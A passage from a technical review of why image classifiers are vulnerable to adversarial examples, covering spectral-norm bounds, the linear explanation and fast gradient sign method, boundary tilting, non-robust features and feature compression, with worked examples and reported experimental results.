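The paper's spectral analysis follows two versions of an input through the network and bounds the distance between them. In layer k, multiplying by the weight matrix Wₖ stretches that distance by at most the matrix's spectral norm, ‖Wₖ‖. Adding the layer's fixed vector leaves the distance unchanged, and the ReLU never increases it. The paper treats max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, as unable to increase it either. For a network of K layers this gives

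‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖δ‖.

This inequality holds for perturbations of any size, unlike the linear approximation. It also means that, at every image, the spectral norm of the input Jacobian is at most the product.

A convolutional layer's full matrix is too large to work with easily, but a convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately. Szegedy's group therefore computed the norm of a small matrix at each frequency and took the largest. For AlexNet, the first version of the paper lists norms of 20, 10, 7, 7.3 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their product is about 5.6 million. The final version from February 2014 gives 2.75 for the first layer and 7.5 for the fourth, reducing the product to 792,792.

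Small norms would guarantee robustness. Replacing σ₁ with the product L in m/(√2 σ₁), the lower bound on the length of a label-changing perturbation, gives a bound that doesn't depend on the linear approximation. For AlexNet, L = 792,792, so with a margin m of 10 the guarantee covers perturbations only up to a length of about 0.000009. The attack's perturbations had an average length of about 2.6, so the guarantee is practically worthless for this network.

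Large norms prove nothing about adversarial examples, as the final version acknowledges. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 makes the product of the norms ten times larger, but it does the same to every margin, so no label changes. The norm of a single layer is even less informative, because in a ReLU network one can double the first layer's weights and biases and halve the second layer's weights without changing the output. The paper's remark that instability can appear as early as the first convolutional layer is therefore weakly supported, because that layer's norm depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

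### Why the product is loose

The product assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation by its maximum. That requires each layer to send its own top singular vector to the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose a network has two layers of weights:

- W₁ has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), so its norm is 4.
- W₂ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 3), so its norm is 3.

The product of the norms is 12. With both hidden units on, the Jacobian W₂W₁ has rows (4, 0) and (0, 3), and its norm is only 4, because the first layer stretches the first coordinate most and the second layer stretches the second coordinate most. If W₂ instead had rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), its norm would still be 3. The Jacobian would then have rows (12, 0) and (0, 1), and the bound would be exact.

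Inactive ReLUs can remove the top direction. In the aligned network, switching off the first hidden unit changes the first row of the Jacobian to (0, 0) and reduces the norm from 12 to 1. But switching off a unit can raise the gain if it had been cancelling another unit in the next layer.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated how much the bound overestimates by ignoring the alignment between two adjacent layers. Let u be the direction of the first layer's largest output and v the direction that the next layer stretches most. When each layer's other singular values are negligible, the bound can be multiplied by the largest possible value of |Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢ|, where sᵢ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. This value is largest when the active units are either all those with positive products uᵢvᵢ or all those with negative ones. For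 random unit vectors in many dimensions, either choice gives a value near 1/π, or about 0.32. A network with five layers of weights has four such factors, which together make the bound about 100 times smaller.

Trained layers don't meet these conditions exactly. Their second singular values may be large, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the singular vectors of successive layers are not independent. Scaman and Virmaux also prove that computing a network's exact greatest gain is NP-hard even with two layers of weights, but they approximated it with a fine grid search for networks with only two inputs. In a trained network with four layers, the product of the norms was 33.0 and the search found a gain of 6.56. With ten layers the figures were 19,248 and 17.1, so the bound was over a thousand times the gain found. Their refined bound, which allows for misalignment,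 was still 2,463 for the ten-layer network.

Bounds for a single image can be much tighter, because we know which units are inactive and output zero. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, track these zeros from layer to layer. Their bounds for AlexNet and VGG-16, another large image classifier, are tighter than the global ones and guarantee robustness to larger perturbations than earlier methods could.

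### Layer norms, not singular vectors of the network

Scaman and Virmaux rightly credit Szegedy's group with the first upper bound of this kind on a network's gain. The 2013 paper gives singular values only for separate layers, not for the whole network's input Jacobian, and it gives no singular vectors. A norm bounds the greatest gain but doesn't identify the perturbation that achieves it, so the analysis offers no evidence that the top singular vector predicts an attack. The analysis also led to the idea of penalising layer norms during training, but Roth and colleagues later found that this can fail to reduce the Jacobian's singular values.

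Zou, Balan and Singh computed the top singular vector of a Jacobian for a trained AlexNet in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). They used the Jacobian of the last convolutional layer's features, not of the logits. The product of the five convolutional layers' norms was 2,510, while the Jacobian's largest singular value over 500 ImageNet images was 1.44, about 1,700 times smaller. A sample of 500 images can miss the worst case, but the gap is so wide that the product is a poor estimate of the largest singular value at typical images. Zou and colleagues attribute the gap to misaligned layers and to the shrinking effect of ReLUs and max-pooling.

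They then moved 50 images along their top singular vectors until AlexNet changed its label. This took steps with lengths on the order of 1,000 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or roughly 1% of the length of the image vector. Steps of the same length in random directions usually did not change the label, but random directions are a weak comparison, and the group did not test the loss gradient. By the time the label changed, the gain along the singular vector had fallen far below its initial value. The linear approximation therefore greatly overestimated how much the features would change at that distance, even though moving along the singular vector still changed the label.

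### Low-probability pockets

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network that classifies new images well could fail on almost identical ones. They proposed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of the input space, so improbable that they almost never turn up in a test set or in random samples around an image. Yet they wrote that the pockets are dense, much like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies near virtually every test image. They described the network's output as a highly non-linear function of its input, and Machado and colleagues call their account the high non-linearity hypothesis. Szegedy and colleagues offered this account tentatively and acknowledged that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

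The comparison with the rational numbers can't be literally true. Every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. But the product bound implies that every image with a positive margin has a small ball around it in which the label never changes, so adversarial examples may be close to the image but not arbitrarily close.

The paper's own experiments also fit poorly with small pockets. When the group lengthened the perturbations made for A, B and C by more than half, each network still misclassified all of the images altered for it. If the pockets were small, many of the longer perturbations should have passed right through them. This shows that the misclassified regions are long in one direction, but they could still be narrow. The result for linear classifiers is a more serious problem for the hypothesis, because a linear classifier divides the input space with flat boundaries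 and has no pockets, yet one of them was as fragile as the networks with hidden layers. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected the pockets in favour of the linear explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

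## Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014: the linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues started from linear classifiers, whose adversarial examples the pockets hypothesis could not explain. They argued that having many input dimensions is enough to make a linear classifier vulnerable to small perturbations, and that neural networks are linear enough to be vulnerable too.

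### Many small changes that add up

Consider a two-class classifier that computes the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η, the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, each product is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The perturbation that raises the score most is therefore

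η = ε sign(w),

and it raises the score by ε‖w‖₁. With n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m, this equals εmn. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

Suppose all 3,072 weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier have size 0.05 and ε is 8/255. If every pixel value changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, each contributes only 0.0016, but the total shift is 4.8. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift is εm√n, or 0.087. The worst perturbation shifts the score √n ≈ 55 times as much as random signs typically do. With unequal weights the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is smaller.

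The group connected this sum to the limited precision of images. An 8-bit image stores each pixel value to the nearest 1/255, so a classifier should ignore changes smaller than that. In the example, changes half that size would still shift the score by 0.30. Some linear classifiers have margins wide enough that such a shift would not change the predicted class.

In this argument, the shift is proportional to n for a fixed ε. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so with weights of the same size the shift would rise from 4.8 to 236. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this scaling in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Networks normally start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, so that sums over more inputs don't grow. The shift then grows only as √n,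 so it is seven times as large for the photograph, or 34.

They proved the √n growth for untrained ReLU networks with a wide range of architectures, then tested it on trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. After training, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability grew with it. The enlarged images contain no new information, and a network that averaged the copies would be exactly as vulnerable as one trained on the originals, so the extra vulnerability came from the classifiers, not the images. Strong enough adversarial training made vulnerability independent of image size, though accuracy began to fall at about that point.

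### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the same kind of step to work on neural networks because designers deliberately make networks nearly linear so that they are easier to train. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, as are maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. Sigmoid units flatten out for large inputs, but practitioners tune them to stay mostly in their near-linear middle range.

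For a network with loss L, the linear approximation at an image x is

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η·∇ₓL.

The second term has the same form as w·η, with the loss gradient in place of the weights. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the step that raises this approximation most is

η = ε sign(∇ₓL),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. This step is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one backward pass, so it is far cheaper than the L-BFGS attack of 2013.

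For logistic regression, the two-class linear model, FGSM is exact at any ε. With labels y = 1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which rises whenever y(w·x + b) falls. The worst perturbation is −yε sign(w), and it changes the loss to

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

The formula printed in the paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only for y = 1. In the paper's test, a logistic regression model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised that rate to 99%. With more than two classes, FGSM may not be exact even for a linear classifier, because the loss gradient combines several margin gradients and a single pattern of signs is rarely the worst for all of them.

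The relation to singular vectors is simplest for a model with a single output, whose Jacobian has one row, the gradient g. The only non-zero singular value is then ‖g‖₂, and the top singular vector v₁ is g/‖g‖₂. The best step is along v₁ under an ℓ2 limit and along sign(g) under an ℓ∞ limit, where the greatest gain is ‖g‖₁.

These two directions can be far apart. The cosine of the angle between them is ‖g‖₁/(√n ‖g‖₂), which is 1 if all entries of g have the same size, about 0.80 (37 degrees) if they follow a normal distribution, and about 0.1 (84 degrees) if 1% of them carry almost the whole gradient. In a ten-class network the loss gradient may also be far from v₁, so a successful FGSM attack is evidence about the gradient, not the top singular vector.

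### Error and confidence under attack

The group tested FGSM on softmax regression (a linear classifier with several classes), maxout networks and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near stored points.

| Data | Classifier | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax regression | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
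| MNIST | Maxout network, adversarially trained | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| MNIST | Shallow RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rescaled | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST perturbations are large. An ε of 0.25 is 64 steps on the 255-step scale, far more than any sensor would discard, and about four times the average distortion that L-BFGS needed against the small MNIST networks of 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy justified this size because MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 figure is in preprocessed units with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't comparable with the usual limit of 8/255. Only the paper's ImageNet example matches the argument about precision. In that example, an ε of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, changed GoogLeNet's label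 for a photograph.

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) tried to separate error from confidence by using FGSM to attack fully connected MNIST networks trained with different amounts of weight decay. The results linked linearity to high confidence in wrong answers, but did not establish that it caused the errors. Even the link to confidence is doubtful, because weight decay makes weights smaller, which affects a network's gain more directly than its linearity and does not necessarily make the network less linear.

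### What a successful step shows

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for their linear explanation. The attack's success shows that a single step, computed from the linear approximation at the original image, is often enough to make the network misclassify the image. But it doesn't show that the network is linear along that step, or that a less linear network would be safer.

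Suppose that after a step of size t in the FGSM direction the margin is 0.6 − 3t − 50t². At t = 0.1, the linear approximation predicts a margin of 0.3, which would leave the label unchanged, but the true margin is −0.2. FGSM succeeds here because of the curvature, and an attacker could not tell this from the error rate alone.

A plot of the logits against ε is better evidence. The group moved one image of a handwritten 4 forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and recorded a maxout network's ten logits. The curves consisted of visibly straight pieces, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε, which is further evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. The straight pieces are less informative than they look, since a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction. How much the slopes change over the length of an attack matters more, and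 one image isn't enough to establish that.

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) restricts the linearity claim to small changes around images in which a convolutional network recognises an object. Near such images, the error of the linear approximation was orders of magnitude smaller than the error from treating the network as linear everywhere.

The evidence for the linear approximation is strongest for very small attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several defences and attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of the loss gradient predicted the networks' vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever defence they used. However, 0.5% is only about a sixth of 8/255, and the result concerns the size of the gradient, not how linear the network is.

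Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked VGG-19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 0.03, close to the usual limit. FGSM succeeded on 66.7% of images, while a version that repeats the step succeeded on 99.96%. They then computed the gradient as if some of the later ReLUs were absent, which deliberately makes the derivative inaccurate. A single step along the signs of this gradient succeeded on 92.5% of images. So the exact linear approximation at the original image was not the best available guide to a step of that size.

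ImageNet networks also depart from linearity over longer distances. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved a photograph of an anemone fish along the loss gradient of VGG-16. If the network were linear, moving against the gradient would make the correct label more secure, but the predicted label changed much sooner than it did in a random direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along FGSM directions than along random ones.

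### The comparison with RBF networks

If linearity causes adversarial examples, less linear models should resist attack. Each class output of a shallow RBF network is high only near a stored centre and falls towards zero in every direction away from it. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks naturally immune, in the sense that they have low confidence when FGSM fools them. The average confidence of the network they tested was 60.6% on unaltered images and 1.2% on the adversarial images it misclassified.

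The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the altered images. Its confidence is also on a different scale from a softmax network's. A softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10%, so an average of 1.2% is possible only because the RBF outputs need not sum to 1.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of linearity. Shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, and when the group tried to train deeper models with quadratic units, every model that resisted attack also had a high error on its training images. Akhtar and colleagues cite later support for the role of linearity from Krotov and Hopfield's study of Dense Associative Memory models, which classify inputs using stored patterns.

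The group also fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to its MNIST classifiers and counted any class probability above 50% as an error. The error rate was 0% for the RBF network, 59.8% for softmax regression and 98.35% for the maxout network. Softmax regression and maxout are both built from linear parts, and linear scores can become extreme far from the training data. This explains why both did worse than the RBF network, but not why softmax regression, which is exactly linear, did better than maxout.

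### Adversarial training on MNIST

Because FGSM is cheap, the group could generate new adversarial examples throughout training. Their training objective gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

½L(x) + ½L(x + ε sign(∇ₓL)).

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show what this does when ε is small. Substituting the linear approximation for the second loss turns the objective into

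L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖₁,

which is ordinary training plus a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training with an explicit gradient penalty and training on adversarial examples gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

On MNIST, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on unaltered test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782% error over five runs with adversarial training and had 1.14% error without it. Its error under FGSM was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. Training on random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel left the FGSM error at 86% to 90%. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation is that random noise has an average dot product of zero with any fixed gradient, so it seldom moves an image much in the direction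 that causes errors.

Averaging the outputs of several networks also helped little. FGSM fooled an ensemble of twelve maxout networks on 91.1% of images. Adversarial training did much better, at 17.9%, but that figure was measured against the same one-step attack used in training. Networks trained this way can still fail against attacks that take several steps.

### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

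The linear view offers a simple explanation for transfer. To first order, a perturbation raises another network's loss whenever it has a positive dot product with that network's loss gradient, and it changes the label if it is long enough. Many directions meet this condition. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) calculated how many of them can be perpendicular to each other. If a perturbation can be up to k times as long as the shortest one that succeeds in the linear model, each useful direction must have a cosine of at least 1/k with the gradient. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, so there can be up to k² of them. With an ℓ2 limit of 5 on MNIST, the group found an average of 44 directions that fooled one fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. For two convolutional networks,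 the figures were 15 and 2.

This doesn't explain why different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. That classifier has similar weights when trained on different samples of the data, so perturbations aligned with one model's weights should also align with another's.

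To test this, they altered MNIST images to fool a maxout network and gave the ones it misclassified to the other two models. Softmax regression chose maxout's wrong label for 54.6% of them and the RBF network for 16.0%. Among images that both models in a pair misclassified, the agreement with maxout was 84.6% for softmax regression and 54.3% for the RBF network. The hypothesis predicts this higher agreement for softmax regression, which is linear. But agreement on labels only indirectly measures how similar the weights are, and the paper reports no angles between the models' gradients. Some digits also look alike, which would make any two classifiers agree more often than chance. The group instead attributed the RBF network's agreement to a strong linear component in its behaviour.

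Liu and colleagues measured the angles between the loss gradients of five networks on ImageNet and concluded that the account fails there. The average cosines were only 0.01 to 0.04. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports a similar figure, 0.024, between the networks used to build a standard attack and those it was tested on. Yet in Liu and colleagues' experiments, a single step along VGG-16's gradient, with a root-mean-square change of about 24 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, reduced the other four networks' accuracy to between 7% and 20%. Random noise of about the same size left it between 67% and 86%.

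A cosine of 0.02 is small, but it is larger than the 0.003 or so that is typical of two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions, the size of a 224 by 224 colour image. In the linear model, a step along one network's gradient then raises the other's loss by a fiftieth as much as a step of equal length along the other's own gradient. Long steps may still transfer to some extent, but the gradients are much less aligned than they would be if the networks had similar weights. Liu's group pointed instead to the networks' decision boundaries, which nearly coincided in the plane they plotted around one image.

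The similar-weights account has more support in simpler settings. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that linear classifiers trained on independent samples from one distribution share adversarial directions with high probability. Tramèr and colleagues found such a direction without using any model, by subtracting the average MNIST image of a 3 from the average image of a 7. Shifting images along it by an ℓ2 distance of 4 reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%.

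They also built a case in which transfer fails. They added two pixels to each image of a 3 or a 7. The pixels' signs differ in one class and match in the other, a pattern that a quadratic model can use and a linear one can't. Both models remained vulnerable to adversarial examples, but neither model's examples fooled the other. Transfer therefore depends on whether models learn the same features from the data. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies two further factors, the alignment of the two models' gradients and the size of the target model's gradient.

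In the most direct test, Guo and colleagues made the attacker's own network more linear by removing the ReLUs from the last two blocks of VGG-19. They then used it to craft attacks on a separate network, a wide ResNet. With repeated steps, the success rate rose from 64.3% to 76.7%, and to 91.4% after the best amount of retraining. With single steps, it first fell from 39.5% to 28.7%, because removing the ReLUs had made VGG-19 less accurate, then rose to 55.4% after retraining. The group called the linear hypothesis "partially verified". Their result supports the idea that perturbations that fool several networks are easier to find with a more linear model. It doesn't show whether linearity made the attacked networks fragile, because those networks stayed the same throughout.

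## Linear classifiers that resist attack, and what makes others vulnerable

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) described a linear classifier with 10,000 input dimensions and no adversarial examples. They concluded that a linear classifier is vulnerable because of the position of its boundary, not the number of input dimensions. Later researchers have asked why training produces boundaries that leave classifiers vulnerable.

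### More inputs, larger margins

Tanay and Griffin objected that as the number of pixels grows, the score w·x can grow as fast as the shift an attacker can cause. Suppose an image scores 10 and the worst perturbation shifts the score by 2. An image with four times as many similar pixels would score about 40, and the worst perturbation would shift that score by 8, which is still a fifth of it.

They tested this with linear support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. One SVM separated handwritten 3s from 7s at the usual 28 by 28 pixels. Another did the same with the images enlarged by interpolation to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. A perturbation needed an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones to make the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits. Both lengths correspond to a root-mean-square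 change of 0.16 per pixel, so 51 times as many pixels hardly helped the attacker.

Interpolation makes this result more likely, because each new pixel nearly repeats its neighbours and contributes to the score in the same way. But the convolutional networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images became more vulnerable. So enlarging the images can, but does not necessarily, make a classifier more vulnerable.

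Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero, gave the right half equal weights, and classified new images perfectly. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, changing 5,000 pixels by half their range. A perturbation of 8/255 per pixel covers a sixteenth of that distance. To make the SVM equally confident in the other class, the attacker has to turn a black half white, and a person would agree with the new label. Thousands of small changes do add up in this classifier, but the margin is a sum over the same pixels.

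Tanay and Griffin admit that these classes are very artificial, but their remaining objection concerns real images. The perturbation that fools logistic regression on 3s and 7s is large and smooth and looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the one that fools GoogLeNet on a photograph is invisible and looks like noise. They argue that the first kind of failure does little to explain the second.

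### How a tilted boundary loses its margin

Suppose two classes have their means at μ and −μ, and a linear classifier has a boundary through the midpoint with unit normal vector c. The distance from each mean to the boundary is

|c·μ| = ‖μ‖ cos δ,

where δ is the angle between c and μ. The nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer mean, has δ = 0 and leaves the full distance ‖μ‖. If the boundary tilts by 85 degrees, the distance falls to 0.087‖μ‖.

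A tilt this large need not cause errors on ordinary data. Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the second only 0.01. The untilted classifier has weights (1, 0), and the classifier tilted by 85 degrees has weights (0.087, 0.996). The second coordinate is usually so close to zero that it has little effect on the tilted classifier's score. If the coordinates are normally distributed, both classifiers misclassify fewer than one input in 100,000. An attacker can reach the tilted boundary from a class mean with a step of 0.087, almost entirely along the second coordinate. That step is about nine times the coordinate's standard deviation, so ordinary data almost never contain such an input.

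Both classifiers are exactly linear and have the same gain with weight vectors of length 1. But the untilted one tolerates perturbations more than eleven times as long as the tilted one does.

Tanay and Griffin define the strength of the adversarial examples as the angle δ, provided the boundary passes near the midpoint between the means. They also derive how many labels change as a boundary tilts. In one example, the data are normally distributed with a million times less variance along the tilting direction than across it, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels.

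### Overfitting and regularisation

To see what makes a trained boundary tilt, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise. No classifier can label noise images reliably, so the lowest possible error rate on new images is 2.5%. A regularised SVM, which is allowed to misclassify some training images, had a training error of 2.2% and a small tilt. Without regularisation, the SVM reached zero training error by finding a direction that happened to separate the noise images in the training set but doesn't separate new ones. The perturbations that fooled this SVM were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those for GoogLeNet, even though it was linear.

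They then varied the regularisation on the original 3s and 7s. The last column of this table is the cosine of the tilt, which is the remaining distance as a fraction of the nearest-centroid classifier's distance.

| Linear SVM | Tilt | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| Half-images with 5% noise, regularised | 2.9° | 0.999 |
| Half-images with 5% noise, unregularised | 87.3° | 0.047 |
| 3s and 7s, strongest regularisation | 4.3° | 0.997 |
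| 3s and 7s, weakest regularisation | 82.8° | 0.125 |
| 3s and 7s, each pixel normalised first | 85.5° | 0.078 |

Test error on the digits was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. As regularisation weakened to that level, the tilt of the boundary made the classifier more accurate. With still weaker regularisation, the boundary tilted further along directions in which the images vary little, and test error rose.

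The last row shows that a well-regularised classifier can still be fragile. Normalising each pixel enlarges directions of low variance, so a penalty on large weights no longer discourages the classifier from using them. With the regularisation that performed best after normalisation, test error fell to 1.2%, but the tilt was larger than at any setting on the raw pixels. An ℓ2 penalty therefore prevents this kind of tilt only when the classifier's inputs are raw pixel values, and the later layers of a deep network operate on the outputs of earlier layers instead.

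Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks are fragile because of a non-linear version of the same overfitting, but they did not test this. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* offers indirect support. The researchers trained ten shallow classifiers on CIFAR-10 and removed the training images that all ten misclassified. A deeper network trained on the remaining images was more accurate on adversarial test images and slightly less accurate on clean ones. A control network trained with the same number of images removed at random helps rule out the smaller training set as the reason. Difficult images may force a boundary into awkward positions, as the noise images did with the SVM, though the experiment did not measure the boundary.

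### What the linear explanation still accounts for

The best reply for Goodfellow's group is that their argument describes how small changes add up, given a classifier whose weights are spread over many inputs. A tilt explains why the distance to the boundary is short in ℓ2 norm. It does not explain why an attacker can cover that distance without changing any single pixel much. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the smallest change per pixel that takes a class mean to the boundary is

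‖μ‖ cos δ / ‖c‖₁.

Suppose an image has 784 pixels and ‖μ‖ is 4. If the weights are equal in size and the boundary is not tilted, ‖c‖₁ is 28 and the attacker must change every pixel by 0.14. If the boundary is tilted by 85 degrees and the weights are still equal in size, a change of 0.012 per pixel is enough, or about 3 steps on the 255-step scale. If the tilted classifier puts nearly all its weight on one pixel, the attacker must change that pixel by 0.35, far beyond the usual limits. The attack is therefore imperceptible only when the boundary is tilted and the weight is spread over many pixels.

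Tanay and Griffin are right that the linear argument doesn't predict which classifiers will have small margins. Whether a linear classifier is fragile depends on the data and on how training uses low-variance directions.

### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether fragile directions are useless for classifying new images, as they would be if they came only from overfitting. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has perturbed every image to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful.

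They started with ordinary training images and an ordinary trained network. For each image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made the network predict it, and relabelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might therefore carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

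| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to classify natural images.

In the random version, a perturbation may slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, so a network could gain some accuracy from robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Goh, who found that this effect accounts for a small amount of accuracy. The fixed version rules it out. If every dog is relabeled "cat", visible dog features predict "cat" during training, and a network that relied on them would call clean dogs cats. Reaching 43.7% accuracy under these conditions is strong evidence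 that the network learned something useful from the perturbations. It also counts against overfitting as a full explanation of adversarial examples in deep networks, because patterns that only fit one training set would not help on new images.

The group also built a training set with the opposite purpose. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the two produced matching activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The new images mostly contained features that network used. Ordinary training on them produced a network with considerable robustness on the standard test set. When the group repeated the procedure with a non-robust network, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. This counts against the view that piecewise-linear architecture alone makes networks fragile, since ordinary training gave different robustness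 when only the images changed.

A two-class model from the same paper links these features to the tilted boundary. The classes are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier computes the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ, so it gives more weight to directions with less variance. Suppose the first coordinate has means ±1 and standard deviation 1, while the second has means ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second coordinate predicts the class better, but a perturbation of 0.1 is enough to cancel its average signal.

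In this model, adversarial training with small perturbations learns the correct means but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where λ falls as the attack grows. This pretends that every direction is noisier than it is, and the change is proportionally largest where the variance is low. The table takes λ = 10 as an illustration.

| Classifier | Weights | Distance from mean to boundary | Accuracy | Accuracy after an ℓ2 attack of 0.2 |
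|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | (1, 0.1) | 1.00 | 84% | 79% |
| Most accurate | (1, 40) | 0.12 | 99% | 9% |
| Adversarially trained, λ = 10 | (0.84, 0.85) | 0.77 | 86% | 79% |

Here the tilt comes from a real signal that also appears in new data, so training a classifier only for accuracy favors using that signal.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images made with one network, a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from those images. With only five architectures, this correlation is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that attacks transfer between networks that rely on the same non-robust features.

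Some adversarial examples work differently. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Nakkiran constructed examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as flaws specific to one set of weights.

Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small, predictive parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural features, arguing that useful features should also support good general-purpose representations.

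### Feature compression

Another proposal is that a fragile classifier uses only a small part of the difference between classes. Gao, Lu and colleagues proved that a linear network's robustness can fall to about 1/√d of the best possible, where d is the number of inputs. They presented the result in a two-page student abstract at the AAAI conference, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), and gave the proofs in a longer version, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024).

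The theorem concerns artificial data. Let A be a d by d matrix of independent standard normal numbers, with columns a₁ to a_d. For each of the 2ᵈ possible lists of signs z₁, …, z_d, there is one data point

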